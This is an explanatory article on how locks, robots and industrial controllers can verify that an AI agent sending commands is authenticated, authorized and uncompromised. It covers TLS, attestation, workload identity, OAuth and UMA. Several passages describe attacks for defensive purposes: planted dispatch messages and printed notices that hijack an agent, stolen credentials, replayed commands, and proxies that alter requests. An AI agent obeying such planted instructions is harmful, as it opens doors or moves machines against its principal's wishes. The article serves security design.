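# How a device can check that the AI agent commanding it is authorized and uncompromised

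## What a device has to check before it obeys an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and acts on its output, through software tools or machines. Agents now send commands to door locks, delivery robots, laboratory instruments and industrial controllers, and each of these devices needs a rule for deciding whether to obey. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, a wrong command can directly open a door. The rule has to cover authentication, which establishes who sent a command, and authorization, which determines whether the sender is allowed to give it. Using an agent makes both harder because its commands aren't fixed in advance. A language model chooses each one, often after reading text that strangers wrote.

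Suppose a pharmacist expecting a delivery lets a courier company's agent unlock one storeroom between 14:00 and 14:10. The agent calls a hosted language model, which another company runs on its own computers and rents out, and sends the unlock command to the lock over the internet. The lock is the device, the machine that receives the command, and the motor that draws back its bolt is the actuator. The pharmacist is the principal, the person whose authority the agent uses.

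Connected locks had a version of this problem before AI agents existed. *Use Cases for Authentication and Authorization in Constrained Environments* (Seitz, Gerdes and colleagues, 2016) describes a couple stuck in traffic when the wife's parents arrive for dinner. She sets permissions that let her parents open the door and switch off the alarm that evening only, without giving them access to the surveillance footage. In other cases in the collection, a device's owners may be absent and unable to intervene when someone requests access, and the device may have to apply their rules without an internet connection. The pharmacy's lock can face all of these conditions.

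The parents' phone sends the command when a parent presses a button, while the courier's agent sends it at the end of a loop. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. The agent passes the model its instructions and any earlier tool results. The model's output selects a tool or service, the agent calls it, and the result may go back to the model as further context, until the model or the program's own logic ends the task. Any of those results can bring a delivery note or an email into the loop. The lock is also likely to outlast the model. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) points out that models and prompts change within days or weeks, while physical machines can stay in service for decades.

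### Five questions at the storeroom door

When an unlock command arrives, the lock faces five questions:

1. Who is sending it?
2. Did the pharmacist permit it?
3. Is the sender running the software it claims to run?
4. Is the command fresh, or a copy of an old one?
5. Is an open door what the pharmacist wanted at this moment?

It is tempting to run these together, but a yes to one does not give a yes to the next.

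Suppose the courier's agent proves its identity beyond doubt, at 14:30. The lock has the right sender and no permission. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, write the point as a formula:

AuthN(A) ⇏ AuthZ(A, α, r, c, P)

Authenticating agent A does not imply that policy P allows A to take action α on resource r in context c. At the pharmacy, α is "unlock", r is the storeroom, and c includes the time of day. Delegation does not imply permission for every request either. The pharmacist's grant covers a class of operations, and a particular request, such as one for the storeroom next door, can fall outside it. The paper's full description of a request also includes a single-use value, a validity time and the policy version, so that a proof made under last week's rules does not pass under today's. The paper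 offers its larger scheme as a hypothesis with a partial prototype, but the formula needs no experiment because a single counterexample, such as the 14:30 command, is enough to show that authentication does not imply permission.

Suppose the command arrives at 14:03, from the right sender and for the right door, but at noon somebody broke into the courier's server and replaced the agent's program. The keys and the permission are still in place. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) points out that a compromised machine can still present a valid certificate. The paper is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. A certificate proves the machine's identity but doesn't show what software it is running.

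An uncompromised agent may also be unauthorized. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334, 2023) gives the example of a company that checks the health of laptops before they join its network. The company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy one from the same manufacturer. Likewise, the storeroom should stay shut to a rival courier's agent, even if that agent runs the same approved software.

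A command produced by genuine software can also be a replay of an old one. Suppose the courier's unmodified agent unlocks the door at 14:02, the driver drops off the boxes, and the door locks again. At 14:08, somebody who recorded the command sends it a second time. The command came from the courier's agent, approved software produced it, and the permission has two minutes left, but the command is six minutes old and nobody from the courier is there.

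The last gap, an agent acting on false information, is the hardest to close. At 14:05 the agent reads a message in the courier's dispatch system saying that the driver is waiting at the storeroom. The driver is across town, and a thief wrote the message. The agent sends a new command to open the door. The command passes the checks on identity, permission, software and freshness, so the door opens for the thief.

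*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) is built around a similar case. An operator signs an order for a hospital robot to carry a medicine package from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera captures a printed notice directing all packages to Station 103, and the model makes a new plan. The new route involves no collision or speeding, so a safety monitor may well pass it, though the operator never approved Station 103. Comparing the new plan with the signed order exposes the change, because the order names the station. The same check would not catch the thief at the pharmacy, because that command names the permitted door at a permitted time. To refuse it, the lock would need more information, such as whether a driver is standing outside.

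RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, described part of this problem before anyone wrote about agents and locks. Its "Critical Infrastructure Control" use case concerns an organisation that connects potentially harmful equipment to a network, such as power grids, traffic control or hazardous chemical processing. The organisation needs to ensure that only authorized code and authorized users control the equipment. Before the equipment accepts a command, it therefore requires assurance that the requesting device or application "has not been compromised" and that whoever is behind the request acts within the applicable policy.

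The use case is a few sentences long and specifies no protocol. Its two conditions, uncompromised and within policy, are more closely linked for the software its readers would have had in mind than for an agent. An unmodified control program does what its programmers wrote, including any mistakes, but an unmodified agent may follow a stranger's instructions if they reach the model.

### The threats

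A thief who copies the courier's agent's credential, the data it uses to prove its identity (typically a key or a password), can send commands from any machine. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal to keep agents' keys in hardware, describes what agents carry today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets", which work for anyone who holds them.

A hijacked agent still has its genuine software and its own credentials, but it follows instructions that an attacker planted. Planting them is usually called prompt injection, and the instructions can be in text, images or sound that the agent receives as data.

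In model substitution, the agent runs on a different language model from the one the courier company declared or the pharmacist approved. The lock receives the same unlock command either way. Substitution is not necessarily hostile. *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025) describes agents whose models, tools and policies change often and unpredictably while a single connection stays open.

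Replay means sending a once-valid permission or command again, as the eavesdropper did at 14:08.

Another machine can also pose as the lock and collect the agent's permission, or report that the door is locked when it is open. The Authorization Information Format, a specification for small connected devices that the RFC Editor published in August 2022, lists among their basic needs deciding which operations to treat as authorized, confirming that a permission belongs to the requester they authenticated, and making sure that the machines they contact are the ones they intended. For critical commands, Mihalcea would require the receiving machine, such as an industrial controller, to prove its integrity before the operator sends anything.

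### Six tools

Most of the defences combine a few standard parts. The definitions here follow the *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find data that produces a chosen string, or two different inputs that produce the same string, so a command's hash serves as its fingerprint. Both sides must encode the command as the same bytes, or the hashes will differ.

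A digital signature uses two matching keys. The agent signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the lock checks the result with the public key, which anyone may have. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly this message. The check doesn't show when they signed it, and NIST notes that signatures don't protect against replay, in which an attacker resends an old signed message.

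A message authentication code does a similar job with one secret key that both sides share. The lock uses the code to check that the command came from a key holder and that nobody altered it on the way. But the lock also holds the key, so after a theft an investigator cannot tell from the code which side produced it.

A certificate links a name to a public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for such links. If the lock stores the authority's public key, it can check the name of an agent it has never dealt with before.

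A nonce is a value that a party never uses twice with the same key. The lock sends a nonce, the agent signs it together with the command, and the lock checks that it matches the one it sent. The lock rejects a recorded command because it carries an old nonce. NIST's definition allows a nonce to be predictable, but the exchange that Birkholz and colleagues describe requires an unpredictable one, because an attacker who could predict the nonce could have the answer signed in advance.

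An expiry time is the moment when a credential or permission stops being valid. Kasselman and colleagues require one in every agent credential and recommend short lifetimes to limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. The device needs an accurate clock to enforce the expiry time. If the lock's clock runs twenty minutes slow, the pharmacist's permission still opens the door at 14:25, after it should have expired.

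Birkholz and colleagues list three ways to establish freshness. The parties can keep synchronised clocks and sign the time. They can use nonces, which require an exchange of messages. Or a central service can send everyone a new label, an "epoch ID", at intervals, and receivers reject messages that bear an outdated one. With any of these methods, the sender's condition may change just after it signs, so the receiver has to decide how much delay to tolerate.

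At 14:03, the exchange might go as follows. The agent contacts the lock, which replies with a nonce. The agent's program writes out the command with the storeroom's name and the nonce, signs it, and returns it with the agent's certificate and the pharmacist's permission. The language model takes no part in this step. Kasselman and colleagues forbid the model access to the agent's credentials, because planted text could lead it to disclose them. The lock checks the certificate with the authority's public key and the signature with the agent's public key. It then checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the pharmacist's permission covers the storeroom and the time. If everything matches, the lock moves the bolt.

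This verifies the sender's identity, its permission and the command's freshness, provided only the rightful holder has the private key. It does not show whether the software that issued the command has been compromised, or whether the pharmacist would have wanted the door open.

### Three views of what the lock should trust

One view is that the lock should check a delegated permission and leave the rest to the parties who granted and received it. In practice this means using OAuth, a widely used standard for granting a program limited access to someone's resources, and its extension UMA. An authorization server checks the pharmacist's consent or policy and issues an access token, a record that the named agent may do stated things for a stated time. The lock relies on that server, and it relies on the courier company to run an agent that uses the permission as the pharmacist meant it. Kasselman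 and colleagues work in this tradition. They treat an agent as another piece of running software that needs an identifier and credentials, and they hold that existing standards can supply most of what it needs. An IETF working group has since adopted their draft.

Supporters of a second view also want proof of the software. They rely on remote attestation, in which a machine provides signed evidence of the software it is running and the hardware it runs on. In one case Mihalcea lists, an AI agent must present fresh evidence of its current capabilities, policy settings and permissions before it takes a high-impact action over a connection that is already open. Under this view, the lock relies on the maker of the hardware that produces the evidence, the service that evaluates it, and whoever approved the software. Few people hold this view or the permission view without combining the two. Mihalcea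 wants attestation to complement proof of identity, and Kasselman and colleagues let the issuer of a credential check attestation evidence before issuing it.

The third view is that the lock should trust no agent. Chepuri and Srivastava treat the language model as an untrusted source of proposals, and they assume in their proofs that an attacker controls it completely. The pharmacist would sign a structured mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times, and a small program with fixed rules would compare every command with it. This arrangement still requires trust in the pharmacist's signing key, the checking program, the store of keys, the clock, and the source of the program's information about the door's state. Chepuri and Srivastava concede that their guarantees fail if an attacker takes over the checking program. They also concede that a signature does not show that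 a mission is safe or correctly written, so the lock would open the wrong storeroom if the pharmacist signed for it by mistake.

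## How an agent and a device prove their identities to each other

On all three views, the lock has to verify which agent sent a command, and the agent has to verify which lock it has reached. The usual method for both is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic. When someone opens a web page, normally only the website proves its identity. In mutual TLS, both sides do. Here the agent is the client, because it opens the connection, and the lock is the server.

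### The handshake, message by message

Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, specifies the current version. Before the agent sends a command, the two sides go through a handshake:

1. The agent sends a ClientHello with a random nonce, the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and its half of a key exchange. The lock learns nothing yet about who is calling.
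2. The lock answers with a ServerHello containing its own half. Both sides can now compute the same secret keys, which an eavesdropper who saw both messages cannot do, and they encrypt the rest of the handshake. The agent still doesn't know whose machine it shares these keys with.
3. The lock sends EncryptedExtensions, which settles some remaining options, and a CertificateRequest. If it leaves out the request, the agent stays anonymous.
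4. The lock sends its Certificate. The agent learns a name and a public key, but anyone who has connected to the lock before could have kept a copy of the certificate.
5. The lock sends a CertificateVerify, a signature over the handshake made with the private key that matches the certificate. The handshake includes the agent's new nonce and both halves of the key exchange, so a signature from an earlier connection fails. A signature that an impostor obtained by opening its own connection to the real lock fails too. The agent now knows that the holder of the lock's private key is at the other end.
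6. The lock sends Finished, a message authentication code over the whole handshake, which confirms that both sides have the same keys and saw the same messages.
7. The agent sends its own Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished. Only now does the lock know which agent it is dealing with.

The agent can then send "unlock", and nobody between the two can read the command or change it unnoticed. Rescorla notes that a server, here the lock, may start sending data before step 7, but that the peer receiving it is not yet authenticated. A cautiously designed lock would therefore not report whether the storeroom is open until step 7 is complete.

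The signatures in steps 5 and 7 are proof of possession, because a fresh signature shows that the sender holds a private key without revealing the key. An agent that uses a password or a fixed API key has to send the secret itself, so a fake lock that receives it can use it at the real lock. A fake lock cannot reuse a TLS signature this way because the signature covers only one handshake.

A successful handshake gives the lock a name, the authority that vouched for it, and proof that the holder of the matching key is present. It doesn't establish who built the agent, what code the agent runs or who authorized its deployment, as Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *InterSAGE*. They propose a credential with separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. The paper presents an architecture but no performance tests. Even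 with this credential, a signed statement of which code package the agent should run wouldn't show which one is running.

Two shortcuts can weaken the handshake. If the agent has connected before, TLS 1.3 lets it send data with its first message, before the lock has contributed a fresh nonce. Rescorla warns that the protocol does not guarantee that this early data can't be replayed in another connection, so a lock should refuse unlock commands that arrive this way. A device can also use a pre-shared key, a secret that both sides stored beforehand, instead of certificates. If the installer derived that key from a PIN or password, an attacker who observes one handshake can test guesses against that handshake until one matches.

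### The agent's name, and its copies

The lock needs to interpret the name in the agent's certificate. An IETF working group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is standardising such names for workloads, its term for running software of any kind. They take the form of a web-style address, as in SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an established system that many companies already use. The courier's agent might have this one:

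wimse://courier.example/agents/pharmacy-delivery

The first part, courier.example, is the trust domain, which identifies the organisation that assigns the name. The courier company decides what the rest means.

*Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) requires the receiver to compare the complete identifier. A rival courier can also name an agent "/agents/pharmacy-delivery", and a lock that checked only this part would let it in. The paper also advises against accepting every identifier that starts with a given prefix, since a rule for "courier.example/agents/" would admit the courier's billing agent. The lock also needs a record of which certificate authority may issue certificates for each trust domain. According to *Workload Authentication Using Mutual TLS* (Salowey and Rosomakho, 2026), one organisation can impersonate another's software without this record.

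A name doesn't prove identity, so the agent needs a credential that ties its name to a key. In Kasselman and colleagues' design, a provisioning service examines signals when each agent starts, such as where the program is running and what software it contains, and then issues a short-lived certificate. It repeats the assessment at each renewal. If the courier company discovers a break-in, it can refuse the next renewal, and the agent's access ends when the current certificate expires. Short-lived certificates don't protect against theft of the certificate authority's own signing key. Salowey and Rosomakho point out that the thief can then impersonate agents for as long as receivers trust that authority. If a lock stays on a door for twenty years, somebody has to be able to change which authority it trusts.

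Copies of one agent are hard to tell apart because a company can run the same model weights, instructions and tools in thousands of processes at once, and no copy has physical features that distinguish it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, conclude that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without binding it to hardware. They distinguish the identity of a model (its weights), an agent (a configured deployment), a workload (one running process) and a delegation (what someone authorized it to do). In a survey they cite, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities.

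In the WIMSE format, Rosomakho and Salowey allow an identifier to refer to a role that many copies share, one running instance, or one exact version of the code, with its hash in the name. A joint session of the WIMSE and OAuth working groups discussed which of these an identifier refers to at the IETF's 127th meeting in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, writes that the groups had not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from a particular instance of it. The difference matters when an agent starts a subagent for part of a job, because the service has to decide whether the subagent is the same client. Flanagan reports no agreed answer. She argues that the information a service needs depends on its purpose, and worries that identifiers which persist across services would let someone piece together the activities of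 the person behind the agent.

A role name is enough for the storeroom lock to decide whether to open the door. But if somebody breaks into one of fifty copies of the agent, the courier company will want to shut out only that copy and find its commands in the lock's log. Salowey and Rosomakho forbid unrelated instances from sharing a private key. If every copy has its own key, the lock can at least record which key signed, even when the copies share a name.

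### The lock's certificate

The manufacturer usually gives the lock its identity at the factory by installing a private key and a certificate that contains the lock's serial number. IEEE 802.1AR, the standard for such device identities, calls this factory certificate an "initial device identifier" and one that the owner adds later a "locally significant device identifier". The factory certificate can show that the lock is genuine, but not that it belongs to this pharmacy or is installed on the storeroom door.

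Enrolment gives a new lock a certificate from its owner, which might identify it as "storeroom.pharmacy.example". In the IETF's automated procedure (RFC 8995), the lock first presents its factory certificate to the owner's registration server. The server then obtains a voucher from the manufacturer, a signed statement that the lock should accept the owner's network. The lock checks the voucher with a manufacturer's key installed at the factory, then requests the owner's certificate. If the pharmacy later sells the lock, the next owner can replace that certificate and keep the factory one.

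The agent has to check this name before it sends anything, or a fake lock could capture its access token. The check also matters when every lock is genuine. A courier may serve hundreds of pharmacies that use locks from the same manufacturer, and each lock has a valid factory certificate. If the agent accepts any of them, a wrong address-book entry can send the command to the wrong pharmacy.

Salowey and Rosomakho therefore require the client to match the certificate to the server it meant to reach. A client that connects by hostname must reject a certificate without that hostname, even if the workload identifier is acceptable. This matching has been awkward with workload names. The IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) describes mutual TLS deployments with no clear way to map the address a client called to the name in the server's certificate. Rosomakho and Salowey leave each deployment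 to define this mapping. The courier company would have to keep a list pairing each door's address with the identifier its lock should present, and protect the list from tampering.

### Why ordinary code should do the checking

Comparing two names and verifying a signature are exact computations. An experiment on another kind of security evidence suggests that developers would be unwise to pass the results to the language model as text and let it decide whether to continue.

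*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) studies "NDAI zones", a proposed setting in which an inventor's agent and an investor's agent negotiate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is an area where the processor shields code and data from the rest of the machine. If the agents reach no deal, the program deletes everything they said, so the inventor's agent can safely explain the invention, provided it really is in a TEE. The agent's model cannot observe this directly and has to rely on what appears in its input.

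The researchers gave ten models the role of the inventor's agent, with ten inventions, under four conditions. In one condition, the prompt told the model that it was not in a TEE. In the other three, the prompt told the model that it was in a TEE, and the model had either no attestation tool, a tool that reported a successful attestation, or a tool that reported a failed one. They ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs in all, and a judge model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

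| What the model received | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| "Not in a TEE" | 0.303 |
| "In a TEE", no evidence | 0.445 |
| "In a TEE", attestation passed | 0.468 |
| "In a TEE", attestation failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported sentence raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passing attestation added only 0.023 to that. The small average hides large differences between models. With a passing attestation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o disclosed 0.531 less than it had on the bare claim. Seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. To compare them, Bottazzi and Park divided the change due to the attestation (AE) by the combined size of that change and the change due to the bare claim (CE):

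AE / (|CE| + |AE|)

A model that responds only to a passing attestation scores 1, one that responds only to the claim scores 0, and one that becomes more guarded when the attestation passes scores below 0. The ten models scored from −0.814 to 0.972. All ten disclosed between 40% and 99% less after a failed attestation.

None of the models actually ran in a TEE, and the tool's answers were made up. Disclosure is also an indirect measure of what a model takes to be true, and negotiating over an invention differs from opening a door. Newer models may do better. But in the failed condition, the models became more guarded and still disclosed something, whereas a TLS program ends the connection when it finds a bad signature. That difference doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If the agent's program makes the check, a message such as "this is the pharmacy's replacement lock" doesn't affect the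 result.

### When a cloud service stands in between

Many networked locks keep a connection open to the manufacturer's cloud service instead of accepting connections from the internet. The service passes on customers' commands. The agent and the lock each have a separate TLS connection to the service, so the lock's handshake authenticates the service but does not authenticate the agent. The same thing happens wherever a proxy or load balancer ends one TLS connection and starts a new one.

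The cloud service could add a line to each command naming the agent that sent it. Salowey and Rosomakho forbid a receiver to base its decision on such a line unless something else protects it, because whoever controls the service can write any name there. They have the agent sign the request instead, so that the request carries proof of who sent it.

WIMSE has two ways for an agent to prove its identity, both for HTTP, the web's request format. In each, the agent sends a workload identity token, issued by the courier's identity service, that links a public key to the agent. The agent also sends a proof of possession, which shows that it holds the matching private key, so someone who copies the token can't use it without that key.

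*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) defines the simpler proof, a small signed record containing the intended recipient, an expiry time seconds or minutes away, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. If the request also carries certain other tokens, such as one describing the transaction, the record must include their hashes. The record does not cover the body of the request. If the courier's agent put "lock" in the body, a dishonest cloud service could change it to "unlock" without invalidating the signature. The paper states that the proof token gives no protection against an actively malicious machine in the middle.

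The other approach closes this gap. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) requires the agent to sign the request's method, its path and query, the identity token and a hash of the body. The signature also covers a random nonce, an expiry time and the intended recipient, but not the host name, because proxies often rewrite it. The lock recomputes the hash from the body it received and rejects the command if it differs from the signed hash.

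The agent can also require a signed answer containing the nonce from its request. Otherwise, the cloud service can strip the lock's signature from a reply, and the agent has to accept the unsigned version. A courier who wants to be sure the door locked again should have the agent require a signed answer every time.

Even then, the cloud service can delay or drop a command, or deliver the same signed command twice before it expires. Salowey and Sheffer recommend that the receiver reject nonces it has already seen, but they note that this can fail in a cluster of servers that don't share their records. The check is easier for a single lock, as long as its record of nonces survives a change of batteries. The signature also reaches the lock only if the cloud service forwards the original request. If the service translates the request into a short radio message instead, the lock has nothing from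 the agent to check.

### Keys the agent can use but not copy

All these proofs assume that only the agent can use its private key. *Agent Authenticator* describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. These keys and tokens were in files that any program on the machine could read.

The *Agent Authenticator* design stores keys where neither the model nor the agent's other programs can read them. It borrows from passkeys, which people use to sign in to websites. A passkey's private key can stay in secure hardware, and the browser decides which site the key may sign for, so a convincing fake page cannot get a usable signature. But a passkey needs a human gesture each time, which an agent working alone cannot make.

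In the design, a separate program, the authenticator, holds one key for each agent-service pair. A login at the storeroom would work roughly as follows. The lock sends a challenge. The runtime, the program that launched the agent and controls its network connections, reads the lock's address from the live TLS connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model can request "unlock" but cannot choose the address to be signed. The authenticator checks that the pharmacist's recorded limits allow this action at this lock. It then has the hardware sign the address, the challenge, the action and a counter that rises with each use. If the counter fails to rise, the lock treats the key as cloned and revokes it.

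The signed data also includes a level of assurance, so that a lock can set a minimum without having to recognize every brand of security chip. At level 0 the key is in ordinary software, and at level 1 it is in the operating system's key store. At level 2 the key is in dedicated hardware, but the agent's program is not isolated. At level 3 a TEE protects both the key and the program.

The design is meant for code repositories, package registries and cloud services, and nobody has built it in full. It leaves two ways to misuse a key without copying it. First, malicious software on the same computer can request a signature from the authenticator. The authenticator rejects requests from programs that the runtime did not launch, but some operating systems make it hard to tell which programs those are. Second, the hardware signs a hijacked agent's commands because the runtime launched that agent.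 Still, a key that can't leave the machine can't be used from elsewhere, which is a large improvement on a token in a file.

### Robots, drones and industrial controllers

A pharmacy can buy a lock that supports TLS, but much of the machinery that agents may eventually operate uses protocols that verify the sender's identity less reliably or not at all.

Modbus, which dates from 1979 and is still common in industrial controllers, is the extreme case because its messages have no field in which a sender could prove its identity. A message contains the receiving device's address, a function code such as "write this register", and the data. A controller carries out commands from any machine that can reach it. A secure version, published in 2018, wraps the same messages in mutual TLS and can include the sender's role in the sender's certificate, but older controllers don't support it.

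MAVLink, a protocol for small drones, added optional message signing in version 2. The sender appends 13 bytes containing a link number, a timestamp and a 48-bit code computed from the message and a shared secret key. The drone rejects messages whose timestamps don't increase, which stops a simple replay. The code is a message authentication code rather than a true digital signature, so anyone with the key can send a message under another key holder's sender number, and the drone can't tell which of them sent it.

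The robot software framework ROS 2 can use certificates, but its security features are off by default. When a developer turns them on, each process or group of processes gets a certificate and a signed list of the channels on which it may send and receive. The robot can then refuse an unknown sender. The list doesn't limit what a process sends on a permitted channel, so an agent with access to the speed channel may request any speed. A permissive setting also lets programs without keys start unprotected.

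OPC UA, a standard for connecting industrial machines and software, comes closest to what the storeroom needs. Each application has its own certificate, and the person or account using it logs in separately, so a controller can tell the courier's software from the customer it acts for. Operators can have messages signed, signed and encrypted, or sent without either protection (the "None" setting).

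If a machine cannot check who sent a command, its operator can install a gateway, a separate computer that authenticates the agent and passes on its commands in the machine's old protocol. The machine still obeys anyone who connects to the cable between it and the gateway.

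## The view that delegated permission is enough: OAuth and UMA

Once the lock has authenticated the courier's agent, it must still check what the pharmacist allowed. Supporters of the permission view would use existing standards for this. The courier company gives the agent its own identity, an authorization server issues it narrow, short-lived permissions, and each party records who delegated what to whom.

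Kasselman and colleagues give a detailed version of this view. They describe an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a set of functions that one or more products might perform. They think too many teams are designing agent security in isolation, unaware of earlier work, and risk building systems that won't work together.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, argues that people who deploy agents are repeating old mistakes. They give an agent a person's password, so nobody can tell afterwards which of the two acted. They also give it an API key that grants access to the whole service, then leave the key in a configuration file or a log. NIST concedes that the standards will have to evolve for agents, but says the essentials, such as tokens with a narrow purpose and a single intended recipient, already exist.

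The best argument for this view is the comparison with current practice. If the pharmacist can't easily issue a token, the courier will probably end up with the pharmacist's password, which opens every door at any hour until somebody changes it. A ten-minute permission for one door limits the damage if a thief steals it, an attacker hijacks the agent or the model makes a mistake, and the limit works even if nobody understands the model.

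### The authorization code flow

With OAuth 2.0, which the IETF published in 2012, the pharmacist doesn't have to hand over a password. The standard defines four roles. The pharmacist is the resource owner, the courier's agent is the client, and the lock is the resource server, which controls what the client wants to use. The fourth role is the authorization server, which the pharmacy might run itself or leave to the lock's manufacturer.

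When a user delegates in person, Kasselman and colleagues recommend the authorization code flow. With the usual protection against stolen codes, it goes like this at the storeroom:

1. The agent's program sends the pharmacist's browser to the authorization server. The request contains the agent's identifier, the access it wants and the hash of a fresh secret.
2. The pharmacist logs in to the authorization server, preferably with a passkey, and reads what the agent is asking for. The agent never handles the pharmacist's password.
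3. If the pharmacist approves, the server sends the browser back to the courier's site with a short-lived authorization code.
4. The agent's program sends the code straight to the authorization server, reveals the secret from step 1 and authenticates itself with its own credential. Somebody who copied the code out of the browser can do neither.
5. The server returns an access token.
6. The agent sends the token to the lock with the command "unlock".

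Many households already use a version of this flow to link a networked lock to Amazon's Alexa or Google Home. The manufacturer's cloud service typically checks the token and then sends the lock its own command, so the lock never receives a record of what the customer approved.

A courier with a standing contract might skip the browser. Under OAuth's client credentials grant, the agent authenticates itself to the authorization server and obtains a token on its own behalf. This is convenient, but the token identifies only the agent, so the lock's log won't show which person at the pharmacy agreed to the visit.

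### What the token contains and what the lock checks

Kasselman and colleagues don't insist on one token format. Many servers issue a JSON Web Token, a short signed list of named fields. The pharmacy's might look like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | login.pharmacy.example | the authorization server that issued the token |
| sub | pharmacist-17 | the person who delegated the permission |
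| client_id | the identifier in the agent's certificate | the agent that may use it |
| aud | storeroom.pharmacy.example | the device that should accept it |
| scope | unlock | the permitted action |
| exp | 14:10 | the time at which it stops being valid |

The lock verifies the token's signature with the authorization server's public key, which the installer stored in the lock, and confirms that "iss" names that server. It checks that "aud" matches its own name, because otherwise a token for the pharmacy's front door would also open the storeroom. It checks that its clock shows a time before "exp" and that "scope" includes the action in the command. It should also check that "client_id" matches the agent it authenticated during the handshake, or anybody who copied the token could use it.

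The pharmacist's permission begins at 14:00, but none of the fields in the table specifies a start time. The optional "nbf" (not before) field can specify one, or the authorization server can wait until 14:00 to issue the token.

Kasselman and colleagues expect the receiving machine to combine the token with its own rules, so the lock could stay shut while the burglar alarm is ringing even if the token passes these checks. They also allow opaque tokens, which are random strings that the lock can't interpret itself. These keep the pharmacist's identity out of the token, but the lock needs a working connection to the authorization server each time to look up what the string stands for.

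### UMA: permission from an absent owner

The authorization code flow requires the pharmacist to be at a screen when the agent requests access. That works for an app the pharmacist is using, but the courier's agent belongs to another company and may request access while the pharmacist is serving a customer.

User-Managed Access (UMA) 2.0 extends OAuth to this situation. The Kantara Initiative, an industry association for digital identity, published it in 2018. The specification distinguishes the resource owner from the "requesting party", the person or organisation that wants access (here, the courier company). The owner sets a policy beforehand, and the authorization server applies it.

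To prepare, the pharmacy connects the lock to the authorization server, and the lock registers "storeroom door" as a resource with actions such as "unlock" and "read status". The pharmacist then sets a policy: an agent of this courier company may unlock the storeroom between 14:00 and 14:10 if it has a delivery for the pharmacy. When the agent arrives at 14:03, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The agent sends "unlock" without a token.
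2. The lock tells the authorization server which door and which action the agent asked for. The server answers with a permission ticket, a single-use reference to this request.
3. The lock refuses the command and gives the agent the ticket and the server's address.
4. The agent takes the ticket to the authorization server along with its claims, for example a statement signed by the courier company that this agent is handling delivery 4471.
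5. The server compares the claims with the pharmacist's policy and issues a token.
6. The agent sends "unlock" again, with the token, and the lock checks it and opens.

At step 5, the server may instead ask for more claims, refuse, or reply that it has passed the request to the owner and that the agent should try again later. In that last case, the pharmacist can decide on the request when there is a gap between customers.

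Unlike plain OAuth, UMA lets the pharmacist admit parties without being present, including an agent that the courier company started a minute ago. The lock describes the attempted access in step 2, so the agent doesn't need to be told in advance how to request it. The ticket and the token both apply to one registered door, so the permission is more specific than a bare "unlock".

UMA requires the agent to try the lock twice, with a visit to the authorization server in between, and the lock must be online to obtain the ticket. UMA also leaves out the hardest part of the policy. It defines no language for writing rules and doesn't specify whose claims to believe. If the pharmacist accepts any delivery statement signed by the courier company, and the company generates those statements from its dispatch system, then a thief who can write to the dispatch system can obtain a signed statement that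 opens the door.

UMA is in use, but far less widely than OAuth. Keycloak, a popular open-source identity server, supports it, and the designers of the UK's pensions dashboards chose it to control who may look up a person's pension records. UMA's editors brought it to the IETF in 2019, but no working group adopted it. Kasselman and colleagues don't use it in their rules for agent authorization, and NIST's August post doesn't mention it. This is a little surprising, since UMA is meant for cases where software asks for access while the owner is away, and agents make those cases common.

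### Subagents and other companies

Suppose the courier's agent leaves the last step to a subagent that follows the van. The agent could pass on its token, but then the lock could not distinguish the two, and the subagent could do everything the agent could. Kasselman and colleagues call it an anti-pattern for a tool to forward an agent's token to another service, because this makes the token easier to steal and lets an intruder move from one system to the next.

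OAuth's token exchange, an IETF standard since 2020, avoids this. The subagent sends the authorization server its parent's token and proof of its own identity, and receives a new token. With the identifiers shortened, the new token might include:

```
"sub": "pharmacist-17",
"scope": "unlock",
"act": {
  "sub": "van-tracker",
  "act": { "sub": "pharmacy-delivery" }
}
```

The outer "act" field names the subagent, which is the current actor, and the inner one names the agent that delegated to it. A longer delegation chain has more levels of nesting. An investigator can later read from the token that the pharmacist authorized the delivery agent, which then delegated to the van tracker.

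Under the standard, the lock must base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A pharmacist who wants to forbid subagents therefore has to set that rule at the authorization server. The server can also give a subagent fewer permissions than its parent had, but the standard leaves this to the server's policy.

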